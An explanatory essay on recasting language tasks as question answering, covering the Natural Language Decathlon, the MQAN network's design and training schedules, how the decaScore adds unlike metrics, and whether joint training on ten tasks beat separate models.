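# Recasting language tasks as question answering: the Natural Language Decathlon, GPT-2, and whether breadth shows general skill

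## What does it mean to turn a language task into question answering?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers divide it into tasks, such as translating English into German or summarising a news article, each with its own inputs, outputs and measure of success. To recast a task is to rewrite its examples in the format of a different task without changing what counts as a right answer. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks as questions about a piece of text and trained a single neural network on all of them. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of web pages but which could still attempt several of the same tasks. Neither result settles whether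 a model that does many tasks has some general skill, because the tasks may be alike only in their shared format, and the model's training data may have included most of the material.

### One dataset, one metric, one architecture

In the mid-2010s, a research group working on a language task would usually take the standard dataset for it, design a neural network to suit it, train the network on labelled examples and report a score on examples the network had not seen. Working on tasks separately was already common in 2008, when Collobert and Weston wrote in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* that the field had taken a "divide and conquer approach" and that most researchers studied each task separately. In 2019 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, still summed up the practice as {dataset, task, model, metric} in *The Natural Language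 Decathlon*, a lecture that shares its title with the paper he had written with McCann. He credited this approach with great gains in performance but thought it had also led to "benchmark chasing in each community". Radford and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts".

In such a system the design of the network fixes the task. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the formats that NLP models use, write the common designs as short formulas. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative computes

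Y = CLS(ENC(X)),

where X is the review, ENC is an encoder that turns its words into lists of numbers, and CLS is a classifier that picks one label from a fixed list. A model that compares two texts computes CLS(ENC(Xₐ, X_b)). A translation model has a decoder where the others have a classifier, that is, a component that writes out one word after another: y₁, …, yₘ = DEC(ENC(x₁, …, xₙ)). No symbol in these formulas stands for the task. A classifier with three outputs cannot produce a German sentence, whatever text goes in. A translation network will turn any English sentence into German, including the sentence "Please summarise this article".

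### Three tasks and four scores

A common format has to cover tasks as different as translation, summarisation and inference. Translation and summarisation need free text as output, while inference needs only one of three labels, and researchers score each task differently.

For translation McCann and colleagues used 196,884 training examples from English–German transcripts of TED talks. The usual score is BLEU, which counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples of words also occur in a human reference translation. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that match,

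BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty on outputs shorter than the reference. Take the sentence "Most of the planet is ocean water", with the reference "Der Großteil der Erde ist Meerwasser", and suppose a model gets everything right except the last word, for which it writes "Wasser". Then 5 of 6 words match, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 quadruples. The product is 1/3, its fourth root is 0.76, and on the usual scale of 0 to 100 the sentence scores 76. The translation "Unser Planet besteht überwiegend aus Meerwasser" means much the same as the reference, shares one word with it and scores 0. Researchers soften this by pooling the counts over a whole test set, but BLEU remains a measure of overlap with one person's wording.

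ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. McCann and colleagues averaged three versions of it for their CNN and Daily Mail dataset, which has 287,227 training articles. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, even with gaps. Suppose the reference summary is "Snow closes two schools" and the model writes "Snow closes schools in town". Three words match, out of four in the reference and five in the output, so ROUGE-1 is 67 when precision and recall count equally. Only one pair matches, so ROUGE-2 is 29. The longest shared sequence is "snow closes schools", so ROUGE-L is 67, and the average of the three scores is 54.

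In natural language inference (NLI, called recognising textual entailment in older papers), the model is given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "A woman is selling bread at the market" entails "Someone is selling food", contradicts "The market is empty", and neither entails nor contradicts "The woman baked the bread". Answers are scored by exact match with the reference label, so the total score is the model's accuracy.

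Exact match is a harsh measure for answers that a model copies from a passage. If the reference is "businessman" and the model returns "American businessman", the exact match score is 0. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision P (the share of the output's words that are right, here 1/2) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that the output contains, here 1). The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which gives about 67 on a 100-point scale. For question answering, McCann and colleagues removed articles and punctuation before computing F1.

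These scores are not on the same scale. Random guessing gets about 33 on inference, where the three labels are equally common, and almost nothing on translation.

### Stating the task in words

Radford and colleagues describe the learning of a single task as the estimation of p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system for many tasks needs more than that, because one input can call for several outputs: a reader of an English news report may want it in German, or in one sentence, or may want to know whether it supports some claim. Such a system has to estimate

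p(output | input, task).

Socher's slides describe the change as one from pairs {x, y} to triples {x, t, y}, where x is the context, or the text to work on, t is the task, and y is the answer. Engineers already had ways to supply t, such as a separate encoder or decoder for each task. McCann and colleagues supplied it as a question in plain English. The attraction of a question over a code number is that descriptions of related tasks share words. McCann and colleagues hoped that a model could use those words to connect related tasks, and even to take on a new task from its description.

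A language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far, needs no separate slot for the question. It treats a text as a sequence of symbols s₁, …, sₙ and computes the probability of the whole as a product,

p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

If the sequence begins with the task and the input, the remaining factors give the probability of any output. Radford and colleagues wrote a translation example as one sequence containing "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text.

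Here are three examples, each in the three formats. The snow report is a made-up article: "Heavy snow fell overnight. By morning the council had closed two schools, and buses were running an hour late."

| Task | Task-specific format | Question, context, answer | Text to be continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | An English–German network receives "Most of the planet is ocean water" and returns "Der Großteil der Erde ist Meerwasser" | Question: What is the translation from English to German? Context: Most of the planet is ocean water. Answer: Der Großteil der Erde ist Meerwasser. | Several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its German translation; then "Most of the planet is ocean water =". The model continues with the German. |
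| Summarisation | A summarising network receives the snow report and returns "Snow closes two schools" | Question: What is the summary? Context: the snow report. Answer: Snow closes two schools. | The snow report, then "TL;DR:". The model continues with the summary. |
| Inference | A three-way classifier receives the premise and the hypothesis and returns label 1 of 3 | Question: Hypothesis: Someone is selling food. Entailment, neutral or contradiction? Context: Premise: A woman is selling bread at the market. Answer: entailment. | "A woman is selling bread at the market. Is someone selling food: yes, no or maybe? The answer is". The model continues with "yes". |

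The questions in the third column follow the wording of McCann and colleagues. The equals signs and "TL;DR:" in the fourth column come from Radford and colleagues, who used French where the table has German. "TL;DR:" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" and often precedes a summary. Radford and colleagues did not test inference. The yes, no or maybe format comes from later work with language models, as reported by Sun and colleagues.

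A training example in question format includes a question that describes the task and marks which words are the answer, whereas a text to be continued has no such labels. The translation prompt in the table, for example, contains no mention of translation, so the model has to infer the task from the pattern of the earlier pairs. The "task" in p(output | input, task) can therefore be a demonstration as well as a description.

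### Where the idea came from

Researchers wanted one model for many language tasks before they thought of phrasing those tasks as questions. Collobert and Weston trained a network jointly on six tasks, including labelling words as nouns or verbs, finding names, and working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The tasks shared a table that turned each word into a list of numbers, but each task had its own layers above that table. At each training step, they went to the next task, drew a random example of it, and adjusted the network. One of the six was a kind of language modelling, in which the network learned to tell real stretches of Wikipedia text from stretches whose middle word had been replaced with a random one. Joint training improved the results on who did what to whom, which Collobert and Weston considered the hardest of the six tasks. The network still had no input that described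 a task, so the task it performed depended on which upper layers were used.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2016) argued that "most, if not all" tasks in NLP could become question answering, with questions such as "What is the translation into French?" for translation and "What is the sentiment?" for film reviews. Their dynamic memory network reads an input and a question, goes through the input several times to pick out the relevant parts, and then produces an answer. It beat earlier systems at judging the sentiment of film reviews (88.6 per cent accuracy when sorting them into positive and negative) and at labelling parts of speech (97.56 per cent). But they trained a separate copy of the network for each problem, with some changes to how it took in text and gave answers, and they did not test translation. Their experiments therefore support the claim that one design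 suits several tasks, but cannot show whether one set of learned parameters does.

Other researchers turned to questions to reduce the cost of labelling data. Semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom, traditionally needs annotators who know a linguistic scheme. In "John ate the apple", for example, they must mark John as ARG0 and the apple as ARG1. In *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling*, He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015) replaced the scheme with ordinary questions and answers, an approach they named QA-SRL. The University of Washington project page gives an example sentence about UCD, the Dublin champions of 2006. Its annotation includes "Who finished something?" for the verb "finished", answered by "UCD", and "Who did someone beat?" for "beating", answered by "St Vincents". Anyone who speaks English can write such pairs, and the team collected about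 19,000 from 3,200 sentences.

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) took the approach further in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, and their work comes closest to what McCann and colleagues later did. Relation extraction means pulling facts, such as educated_at(Turing, Princeton), out of text to fill a database. Levy and colleagues paid crowd workers to write question templates for each relation ("Where did x study?") and then filled in the names. For about $1,250 they obtained 1,192 good templates covering 120 relations, which they used to build a dataset of more than 30 million examples. They also altered an existing question-answering network so it could indicate when a sentence held no answer, because most sentences about a person do not include where that person studied.

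The question format helped with relations that were absent from training. An ordinary extractor has no output for a relation that nobody defined in advance, but with the question format, a user who wants to know about codebreaking can ask "Which code did x break?" On unseen relations the F1 score rose from virtually zero to 41 per cent, while new wordings of questions about known relations lowered the score by only 4 per cent in relative terms. Levy and colleagues traced part of the success to regularities that run across relations, such as the fact that the answer to "Where" is a place. This is evidence that a description in words can help a network apply what it has learned to a new case, but the new cases were similar to the old ones. In every item, the network had to copy a phrase about a named entity out of a sentence, and the experiment did not test whether it could move from that to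 a different kind of task, such as writing German.

### Inference as the rival format

Textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, competed with question answering as a common format. The organisers of the first shared contest on entailment, in the mid-2000s, drew their sentence pairs from datasets for translation, information extraction and question answering, and saw inference as a generic way to compare systems built for different purposes. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) automated the conversion, taking datasets in which people had already judged some aspect of meaning and turning those judgements into sentence pairs. For example, a pronoun dataset has the sentence "The bird ate the pie and it died", with a note that "it" is the bird. The recast version keeps the sentence as the premise and adds two hypotheses: that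 the bird ate the pie and the bird died (entailed), and that the bird ate the pie and the pie died (not entailed). *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) used the same approach to produce 570,459 pairs from 13 datasets on seven aspects of meaning. To test whether a model recognises puns, it put "Kim heard that" before the sentence to form the premise and used "Kim heard a pun" as the hypothesis.

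White and Poliak wanted a set of probes more than a single model for all purposes. Separate scores on puns or pronouns help show which kinds of reasoning a model can do, which a high score on a general inference dataset does not reveal. A yes-or-no format is enough for that purpose, but it is too limited to cover every task. Sun and colleagues note that nearly any classification problem fits the format (the review "I love this movie" entails "This is a great movie"), but that it does not extend to tasks in which the model must generate text. For example, an inference model can judge a proposed German translation but cannot write one.

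Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) state in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that question answering is a strictly more general format than natural language inference. Any inference item can be turned into a question by rephrasing its hypothesis as one. "Someone is selling food" becomes "Is someone selling food?", and the answer is yes for entailment, no for contradiction and maybe for neutral. Reversing the rule restores the original item.

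Converting in the other direction, from question answering to entailment, is harder because the dataset builder has to invent false hypotheses. In a story from Kumar and colleagues, Sandra goes to the garden and takes the milk there, while other people go to the hallway and the bathroom. The question "Where is the milk?" and its answer, "garden", combine easily into the entailed hypothesis "The milk is in the garden". But a model that sees only entailed hypotheses will learn to label everything entailed, so it needs false ones too, and the original item doesn't supply any. "The milk is in the hallway" is a fair test, but a model could reject "The milk is in Norway" without reading the story. Gardner and colleagues warn that invented wrong answers easily introduce biases of their own.

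The recast datasets support this. To make non-entailed pairs from paraphrase data, White and colleagues replaced a word with one that annotators had rejected as its paraphrase, which produced hypotheses like "Friday had beautiful forecast". When they checked 100 pairs from that dataset by hand, 85 per cent of the labels were right and only 77 per cent of the hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 98 and 96 per cent for the pronoun data. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) lists the poor fluency of these non-entailed examples as a defect. A model could learn to spot clumsy English without comparing the two sentences. *Curriculum* (2022), a later collection of recast tasks, met the same obstacle with free-form answers, which yield only entailed hypotheses, so the non-entailed ones had to be generated by other means. Models given only part of each input scored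 low, so careful construction can apparently keep the bias down.

Even with perfect wrong answers, the converted item would test less than the original. To answer the question, the model had to find "garden" among all the things it might have written, whereas with the inference pair it only has to accept or reject one candidate. In principle, one could recover the full question by testing every candidate in turn, but the German sentence about ocean water is six words long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10²⁸ answers of that length.

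### "Equivalent" tasks

In a slide from his 2019 lecture, Socher listed language modelling, question answering and dialogue as "3 equivalent Supertasks of NLP". The slide includes no argument for the equivalence, but one is easy to construct. A language model can answer a question by continuing a text that contains the context and the question. Predicting the next word is answering the question "Which word comes next?" with the text so far as context. A conversation is also a text, and each reply is an answer to what came before. Unlike the conversion to inference, these conversions work in both directions without loss, because all three formats allow any string of words as output.

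Socher did not conclude that the three would work equally well for training. On another slide he asked whether a single unsupervised task, one that needs no labelled examples, could solve everything, and he answered "No". Language modelling is such a task. So a researcher can treat two tasks as equivalent, because each can express the other, and still expect very different results from training on them.

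Shared phrasing also doesn't change how difficult a task is. Answering "What is the translation from English to German?" requires as much knowledge of German as translating without the question. Gardner and colleagues illustrate the point with a list that includes "What is 2 + 3?", "Who killed JFK?" and a request for the fastest route to the hospital, which have little in common except that they are phrased as questions. They argue that question answering, like classification, is a format rather than a task.

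Recasting a task can still change how readily a given network learns it. Sun and colleagues report that when labelled data are scarce, classification improves if researchers phrase it as the word prediction on which the network first trained. Gardner and colleagues suspect that a question's wording can also steer a network, so that "Where is CO2 created?" may push it towards answers that are places. Both effects depend on how well a format suits a particular network. They could occur with a single task, so they are not evidence of a skill that several tasks share.

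Tasks can share a question-answering format without sharing any skill. A program could combine ten task-specific models with a few lines of code that identify the task from the question and pass the context to the matching model. It would answer questions for all ten tasks, but the model that translates and the model that judges inferences would be unconnected, so improving one would not help the other. A single network with a single set of parameters is not built this way, but training could still divide it into parts that work almost as separately.

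## How did the Natural Language Decathlon put ten tasks into one model?

In June 2018, McCann and three colleagues at Salesforce published a benchmark, the Natural Language Decathlon (decaNLP), and a model, the multitask question answering network (MQAN). The benchmark consists of ten public datasets, with each example written as a question, a context and an answer. The network has no task-specific parts.

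### Why ten tasks at once

McCann and colleagues thought that research that tunes one design to one dataset and one metric could not produce general language models. They discuss, as an example, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph, so by 2018 the leading systems had stopped writing answers and only predicted where they start and end. This worked very well on SQuAD, but it fails when the answer is not in the text, as with most yes-or-no questions. They concluded that a leading SQuAD model is not necessarily a general question-answering model.

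In his 2019 lecture, Socher said that networks trained to classify photographs were a good starting point for other work in computer vision. He saw no single task that could provide that starting point for language, which requires logical, linguistic, emotional and visual reasoning. He also favored combining the tasks because a company can run one model in its products more easily than ten.

These are good reasons to measure models on several tasks, but they don't show that training on ten tasks produces anything more general than ten skills. The decathlon's score is little evidence either way, because it comes from the same ten tasks that the model trained on.

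### The ten tasks and their questions

| Task | Dataset | Training examples | Metric | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SQuAD | 87,599 | F1 | New each time, such as "In what year did Massachusetts first require children to be educated in schools?" |
| Translation | IWSLT | 196,884 | BLEU | "What is the translation from English to German?" |
| Summarisation | CNN/DM | 287,227 | ROUGE (average of three) | "What is the summary?" |
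| Inference | MNLI | 392,702 | Exact match | A new hypothesis each time, then "Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" |
| Sentiment analysis | SST | 6,920 | Exact match | "Is this review negative or positive?" |
| Semantic role labelling | QA-SRL | 6,414 | F1 | New each time, such as "When is something held?" |
| Relation extraction | QA-ZRE | 840,000 | F1 over the whole dataset | New each time, such as "Who is the illustrator of Cycle of the Werewolf?" |
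| Dialogue | WOZ | 2,536 | Exact match of the customer's goals | "What is the change in dialogue state?" |
| Database queries | WikiSQL | 56,355 | Exact match of the query | "What is the translation from English to SQL?" |
| Pronoun resolution | MWSC | 80 | Exact match | New each time, such as "Who had given help? Susan or Joan?" |

The sizes and metrics come from McCann and colleagues. The sample questions for SQuAD and semantic roles come from *Domain Incremental Lifelong Learning in an Open World* (2023), which reused eight of the datasets.

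Every example has the same question in translation, summarisation, sentiment, dialogue and database queries, while the question changes from example to example in SQuAD, semantic roles, relations and pronouns. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze trained other networks on decaNLP for *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), and they added no task description to those last four datasets because the question already specifies what to do. *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022) counts six types of question in the semantic role data, compared with twelve main types and countless others in SQuAD. For inference, the question is a hypothesis that changes with each example, followed by a fixed list of labels.

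If every example of a task uses the same question, that question carries no more information than a code number for the task. A network can learn to treat "What is the summary?" as a single symbol, and the training data would not penalise it for doing so. Testing MQAN with reworded questions could show whether it did this.

Much of the data needed little recasting. SQuAD was already a question-answering dataset, He and colleagues and Levy and colleagues had already turned semantic roles and relations into questions, and pronoun puzzles of this kind traditionally end with a question. The format fits dialogue and database queries least naturally. In one dialogue example, a customer who wants to eat cheaply on the east side of town asks for a restaurant's postcode and phone number. The right answer is "price range: cheap, area: east; phone, postcode", which records the customer's preferences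 and the details requested. In the database task, the user's actual request, such as "Tell me what the notes are for South Australia", goes into the context with the names of the table's columns. The question field contains only a fixed instruction to translate into SQL, a database query language.

Many relation questions have no answer in the text, so the F1 score for that task uses precision over the cases where the model gave an answer and recall over the cases where an answer exists. For dialogue, the model must get all of the customer's goals right at a given turn. For database queries, McCann and colleagues compare the query itself with the reference, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck. This lowers scores by several points. An MQAN trained on this task alone returned the right result 80.4 per cent of the time but matched the reference query 72.4 per cent of the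 time.

### Adding up unlike scores

The overall measure, the decaScore, is the sum of the ten task scores, each from 0 to 100, so the maximum is 1000. In their announcement of the benchmark, McCann and colleagues say they simply added the scores to keep their own bias out of the weighting. But a plain sum still gives every task equal weight, so a point of BLEU counts as much as a point of accuracy. The paper's best jointly trained model scored 13.7 on translation and 86.4 on the sentiment of film reviews. Doubling its translation score would add 13.7 points to the total, about the same as the 13.6 points gained by correcting every remaining sentiment error.

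The tasks on which models differ most have the most influence on the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes this as an implicit extra weight on tasks with more headroom. *What are the best systems?* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which one metric has a much larger scale than the rest and its ranking becomes the ranking of the whole benchmark. decaNLP avoids that extreme because all its metrics range from 0 to 100, but its tasks still influence the ranking very unevenly. Across the five networks that McCann's team trained on all ten tasks, SQuAD scores ranged from 47.5 to 74.3, while sentiment scores ranged only from 84.7 to 86.5.

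A model that picked at random among the options in each question, without reading any context, would score about 50 on pronouns, about 33 on inference and, if good and bad reviews are equally common, about 50 on sentiment. Those scores would add about 133 points to its total.

The pronoun task is the least reliable part of the decaScore, though it counts for as much as translation. The team compared its models on a development set with 82 pronoun items, so each item is worth 100/82, or 1.2 points. The five jointly trained networks scored between 37.8 and 52.4 on the task, a difference of twelve items that changes the total by 14.6 points. The standard error for a model that gets half the items right is 5.5 points, so none of the five is clearly better than guessing between two names.

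Ranking models avoids the problem of combining metrics that use different scales. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, ranks the models on each metric, averages the ranks within each task, and then averages across tasks, so a lower result is better. This method puts the five joint decaNLP networks in the following order.

| Network | decaScore | Average rank |
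|---|---|---|
| MQAN, trained on SQuAD first | 571.7 | 2.10 |
| MQAN | 562.7 | 2.80 |
| Baseline with self-attention | 546.4 | 3.60 |
| Baseline with self-attention and coattention | 533.8 | 3.15 |
| Simple baseline | 513.6 | 3.35 |

The two versions of MQAN stay on top, but the third-placed network drops to last. Most of its lead over the simple baseline came from SQuAD and database queries, where it was about 19 points ahead on each. Ranks have a fault of their own, since they treat a gap of 0.1 like a gap of 19. (The original paper prints 473.6 for the simple baseline, an error in addition. The leaderboard that McCann and colleagues published with their code has the correct sum.)

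### From question to encoded text

MQAN receives the question and the context as two separate texts, without a task label. Suppose the question is "When is something held?" and the context is a sentence about a boat race "usually held in late February / early March". The network processes them in five steps.

1. Each word becomes a list of 400 numbers. Of these, 300 come from GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and 100 depend on the word's letter sequences. A linear layer reduces the list to 200.
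2. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one word at a time and carries a memory along, goes through each text forwards and backwards. The same LSTM reads both texts. The vector for "held" now also reflects the words around it.
3. In coattention, the network measures the similarity of every context word to every question word and turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1. With these weights it gives each question word an average of the context words that match it, and each context word an average of the question words. The "held" in the question might draw mainly on the "held" in the sentence. The network then uses the weights once more to carry these averages back to the text they came from. A dummy word at the edge of each text takes up the weight of words that have no counterpart.
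4. Each word now has four vectors from the different stages, 800 numbers in all. Two further LSTMs, one for each text, compress them to 200.
5. Self-attention does within each text what coattention does between the two. It computes softmax(XYᵀ/√d)Z, where X, Y and Z are three transformed copies of the text's word vectors, d is the vector length, and softmax turns the similarities into weights. Each word thereby takes in information from all the others, however far apart they stand. After two such layers, a last pair of LSTMs produces the final encoding of question and context.

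The model took the question and the context as two separate texts. The simple baseline joined them into one long string and had to learn where one ended and the other began. In networks trained on one task each, separating the texts and adding coattention raised the SQuAD score from 68.2 to 74.6 and the semantic role labeling score from 67.8 to 74.8.

### Copying or generating each word

The decoder writes the answer one word at a time. At each step it attends to the words it has already written and to the encoded context, and an LSTM condenses the result into a state vector. The decoder uses this vector to compute one set of attention weights over the positions in the context and another over those in the question.

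These weights double as probabilities of copying. If "March" occurs twice in the context, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, then the probability of copying "March" from the context is 0.5. The network computes a further distribution over a fixed vocabulary, the 50,000 most frequent words in the combined training data, for words that it can't copy. It then mixes the three:

p(w) = γ·p_v(w) + (1 − γ)[λ·p_c(w) + (1 − λ)·p_q(w)]

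Here p_v(w) is the probability of the word w under the vocabulary distribution, p_c(w) is its probability under the context pointer, and p_q(w) is its probability under the question pointer. The network sets two switches, γ and λ, to values between 0 and 1 for each word. A high γ puts most of the weight on the vocabulary, and λ divides the rest between the context and the question.

Take a favourable film review with the question "Is this review negative or positive?". Suppose that γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, that the vocabulary distribution gives "positive" a probability of 0.3, and that the question pointer gives it 0.9. The word does not occur in the review, so p_c is 0. Then

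p(positive) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.03 + 0.648 = 0.678.

Nearly all of this probability comes from the question. In a network with only a context pointer and a vocabulary, the formula becomes γ·p_v + (1 − γ)·p_c, and the same γ would give "positive" a probability of 0.03. Such a network can still answer correctly, but it has to learn to raise γ for this task and pick the right word from 50,000.

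During training, the network adjusts its parameters to lower −log p(w) for each word w of the reference answer. The training data don't specify when to copy, so the network has to learn how to set the switches from this loss alone.

### What the question pointer contributed

Inference, sentiment and pronoun questions all contain their possible answers. The simple baseline could copy those answers because its single input string included the question. When McCann and colleagues separated the question from the context and gave the decoder a pointer only to the context, it could no longer copy them. In a network trained only on inference, accuracy fell from 68.5 to 34.7, about what guessing among three labels would give. Adding a pointer to the question raised it to 72.8 and raised the pronoun score from 40.4 to 52.4.

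Socher sums this up in his slides by saying that pointing to the question "is essential". Other figures from the same experiments show that this is too strong. Sentiment questions contain their labels too, but sentiment accuracy was 86.2 without the pointer and 88.1 with it. And when the team trained the networks on all ten tasks together, inference accuracy was 70.4 without the pointer and 70.5 with it. So a network of this design can learn inference without copying from the question, and the 34.7 came from a training run that failed to learn to do so. The published table has one figure per task and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how often training would fail in this way.

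In joint training, the pointer helped on tasks whose answers are not in the question. Translation scores rose from 9.0 to 16.1, summarisation from 15.7 to 23.9 and dialogue from 75.1 to 80.6. McCann and colleagues suggest that direct access to the question helps the decoder choose when to generate a word and when to copy one. If so, the question is useful as a signal of the task even when it supplies no words, but they did not test this explanation separately.

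### The order of training

In the simplest schedule, which the team called fully joint, the network takes one batch of examples from each task in a fixed order, then starts again. Every task therefore gets the same number of batches, whatever the size of its dataset. According to the instructions McCann and colleagues released with their code, a full run takes three days on a single graphics processor and about 500,000 steps, or about 50,000 batches per task. A batch holds up to 10,000 words (with answer words counted five times), more than enough for all 80 pronoun examples. The network would see each of them tens of thousands of times, enough to memorise them all, but its score on new pronoun items stayed at chance.

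When all ten tasks took equal turns, those that lost most from joint training tended to be the ones that needed the most steps to learn alone. The team used that number of steps as a measure of difficulty and sorted the tasks into four hard ones (SQuAD, translation, summarisation and inference) and six easy ones. They then tried two-phase schedules, in which the network trains first on a few tasks and then on all ten. Such a schedule is called a curriculum if it starts with easy tasks and an anti-curriculum if it starts with hard ones.

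| Tasks in the first phase | SQuAD | Translation | Inference | Database queries | decaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all ten from the start) | 70.8 | 16.1 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 562.7 |
| The six easy tasks | 43.4 | 4.3 | 58.9 | 68.6 | 499.6 |
| SQuAD | 74.3 | 13.7 | 69.2 | 58.7 | 571.7 |
| SQuAD, translation, summarisation | 74.5 | 18.7 | 69.6 | 54.8 | 546.2 |
| All four hard tasks | 74.6 | 19.0 | 72.7 | 42.6 | 557.2 |

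Training on SQuAD alone first gave the best total score. This was meant to teach the network to find information in a context before it had to switch between tasks or generate words rather than copy them.

Training on the easy tasks first lowered the combined score by 63 points, with more than 50 of those lost on the four hard tasks introduced later. McCann and colleagues' explanation is that the easy tasks leave the network with internal representations that are of little use for other tasks and interfere with later learning. Scores also fell on four of the six easy tasks. McCann and colleagues report that all six got worse, but dialogue rose slightly and database queries gained 6.6 points.

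A simpler explanation fits much of the table: a task scores higher when the network trains on it early and lower when it is introduced later. Database queries score highest when they are in the first phase, and their score falls with each hard task or group of tasks placed before them, to a low of 42.6. But this does not explain why relation extraction improved from 28.0 to 34.7 when SQuAD went first. Relation questions have the same form as SQuAD questions and often the same kind of answer, a phrase from the text, so a skill learned on one could plausibly carry over to the other.

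The choice of best training schedule also depends on the decaScore, the sum of the ten task scores. The schedule that starts with all four hard tasks beat the one that starts with SQuAD alone on six of the ten tasks, including translation, inference and relation extraction. But its total was 14.5 points lower, because it scored 16.1 points lower on database queries. The team reported no improvement from a longer first phase. In later experiments that Socher described in 2019, the network also received word vectors from a translation model, and a first phase with more tasks raised the total from about 593 to about 609.

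### Where the answers come from

McCann and colleagues also recorded which of the three sources the trained model weighted most for each word it wrote. On SQuAD, semantic roles and database queries, it mostly copied from the context, which contains the needed words. It did the same for summaries, which consist largely of words from the article. On sentiment, inference and pronouns, it mostly copied from the question. For translation and dialogue, it generated words from the vocabulary, because German words and the names of dialogue fields rarely occur in the context. It also did this for relation extraction, because half of the examples require the word "unanswerable".

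The team found no mixing of tasks in the answers it sampled. German words appeared only in English-to-German translations, and the model answered sentiment questions only with "positive" or "negative". So a single set of parameters was enough to keep the ten tasks separate when the model was given the original questions.

Any model that scores well on these datasets would copy in much the same pattern, because a German sentence has to come from the vocabulary however much the network understands. The network may not have needed the questions to tell the tasks apart. Mueller and colleagues note that a network can learn to recognise a task from its input texts alone if they are distinctive enough, and several of decaNLP's contexts are. An inference context begins with the word "premise", and a database context begins with a list of a table's columns.

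## Did one model for ten tasks do better than ten separate models?

The joint model did worse than the separate models on eight of the ten tasks. McCann and colleagues trained MQAN on each task alone and then on all ten together, with the same design and number of parameters each time. The ten separate networks' scores total 586.1. The joint network's total was 562.7, or 571.7 when it trained on SQuAD first.

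### Task by task

The two columns on the right of this table hold later results, which Socher presented in his 2019 lecture.

| Task | Separate | Joint | Joint, SQuAD first | Separate, 2019 | Joint, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 75.5 | 70.8 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Translation | 25.5 | 16.1 | 13.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 |
| Summarisation | 24.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 23.8 |
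| Inference | 72.8 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 88.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Semantic role labelling | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Relation extraction | 15.6 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 | 47.0 |
| Dialogue | 84.4 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| Pronoun resolution | 52.4 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| Total | 586.1 | 562.7 | 571.7 | 618.2 | 616.8 |
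| Total without relation extraction | 570.5 | 534.7 | 537.0 | 591.2 | 569.8 |

Researchers call it negative transfer when joint training lowers a task's score and positive transfer when it raises the score. Under plain joint training, translation lost 9.4 of its 25.5 points and database queries lost 10.6 of 72.6, together more than half of all the points lost. Several of the other losses were small. Summarisation fell by 0.1 points, and the 3.6 points lost on pronouns amount to three items out of 82.

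Each figure comes from a single training run, but McCann and colleagues made the same comparison with their three simpler networks, and the largest effects appeared in all four designs. Joint training lowered scores on translation and database queries and raised them on relation extraction and semantic roles. MQAN, the best of the four designs, lost the most overall. The simple baseline lost only about 5 points, with scores adding up to 518.8 when trained separately and 513.6 when trained jointly. (The joint total is misprinted as 473.6, which would make the loss about 45.)

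### The gain on relation extraction

The relation extraction score rose from 15.6 to 28.0 with joint training, the largest change in either direction. This dataset's test questions concern relations that do not occur in the training data. The separate network did badly despite having 840,000 training examples, more than any other task offers, so it was not short of examples. Those examples cover a limited set of relations, and joint training adds tens of thousands of SQuAD questions about other things. McCann and colleagues took the gain as support for the view that multitask learning improves generalisation to unseen cases. The four separately trained designs scored between 15.6 and 20.0 on this task and the four jointly trained ones between 28.0 and 31.7, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

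The separate networks were a weak baseline, however. Levy and colleagues had reached a score of 41 on unseen relations, though not necessarily on the same questions. It is also unclear how many of the other nine tasks helped. A network trained only on SQuAD and relation extraction could have shown whether translation or sentiment added anything, but McCann and colleagues report no such experiment.

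### How the gap closed

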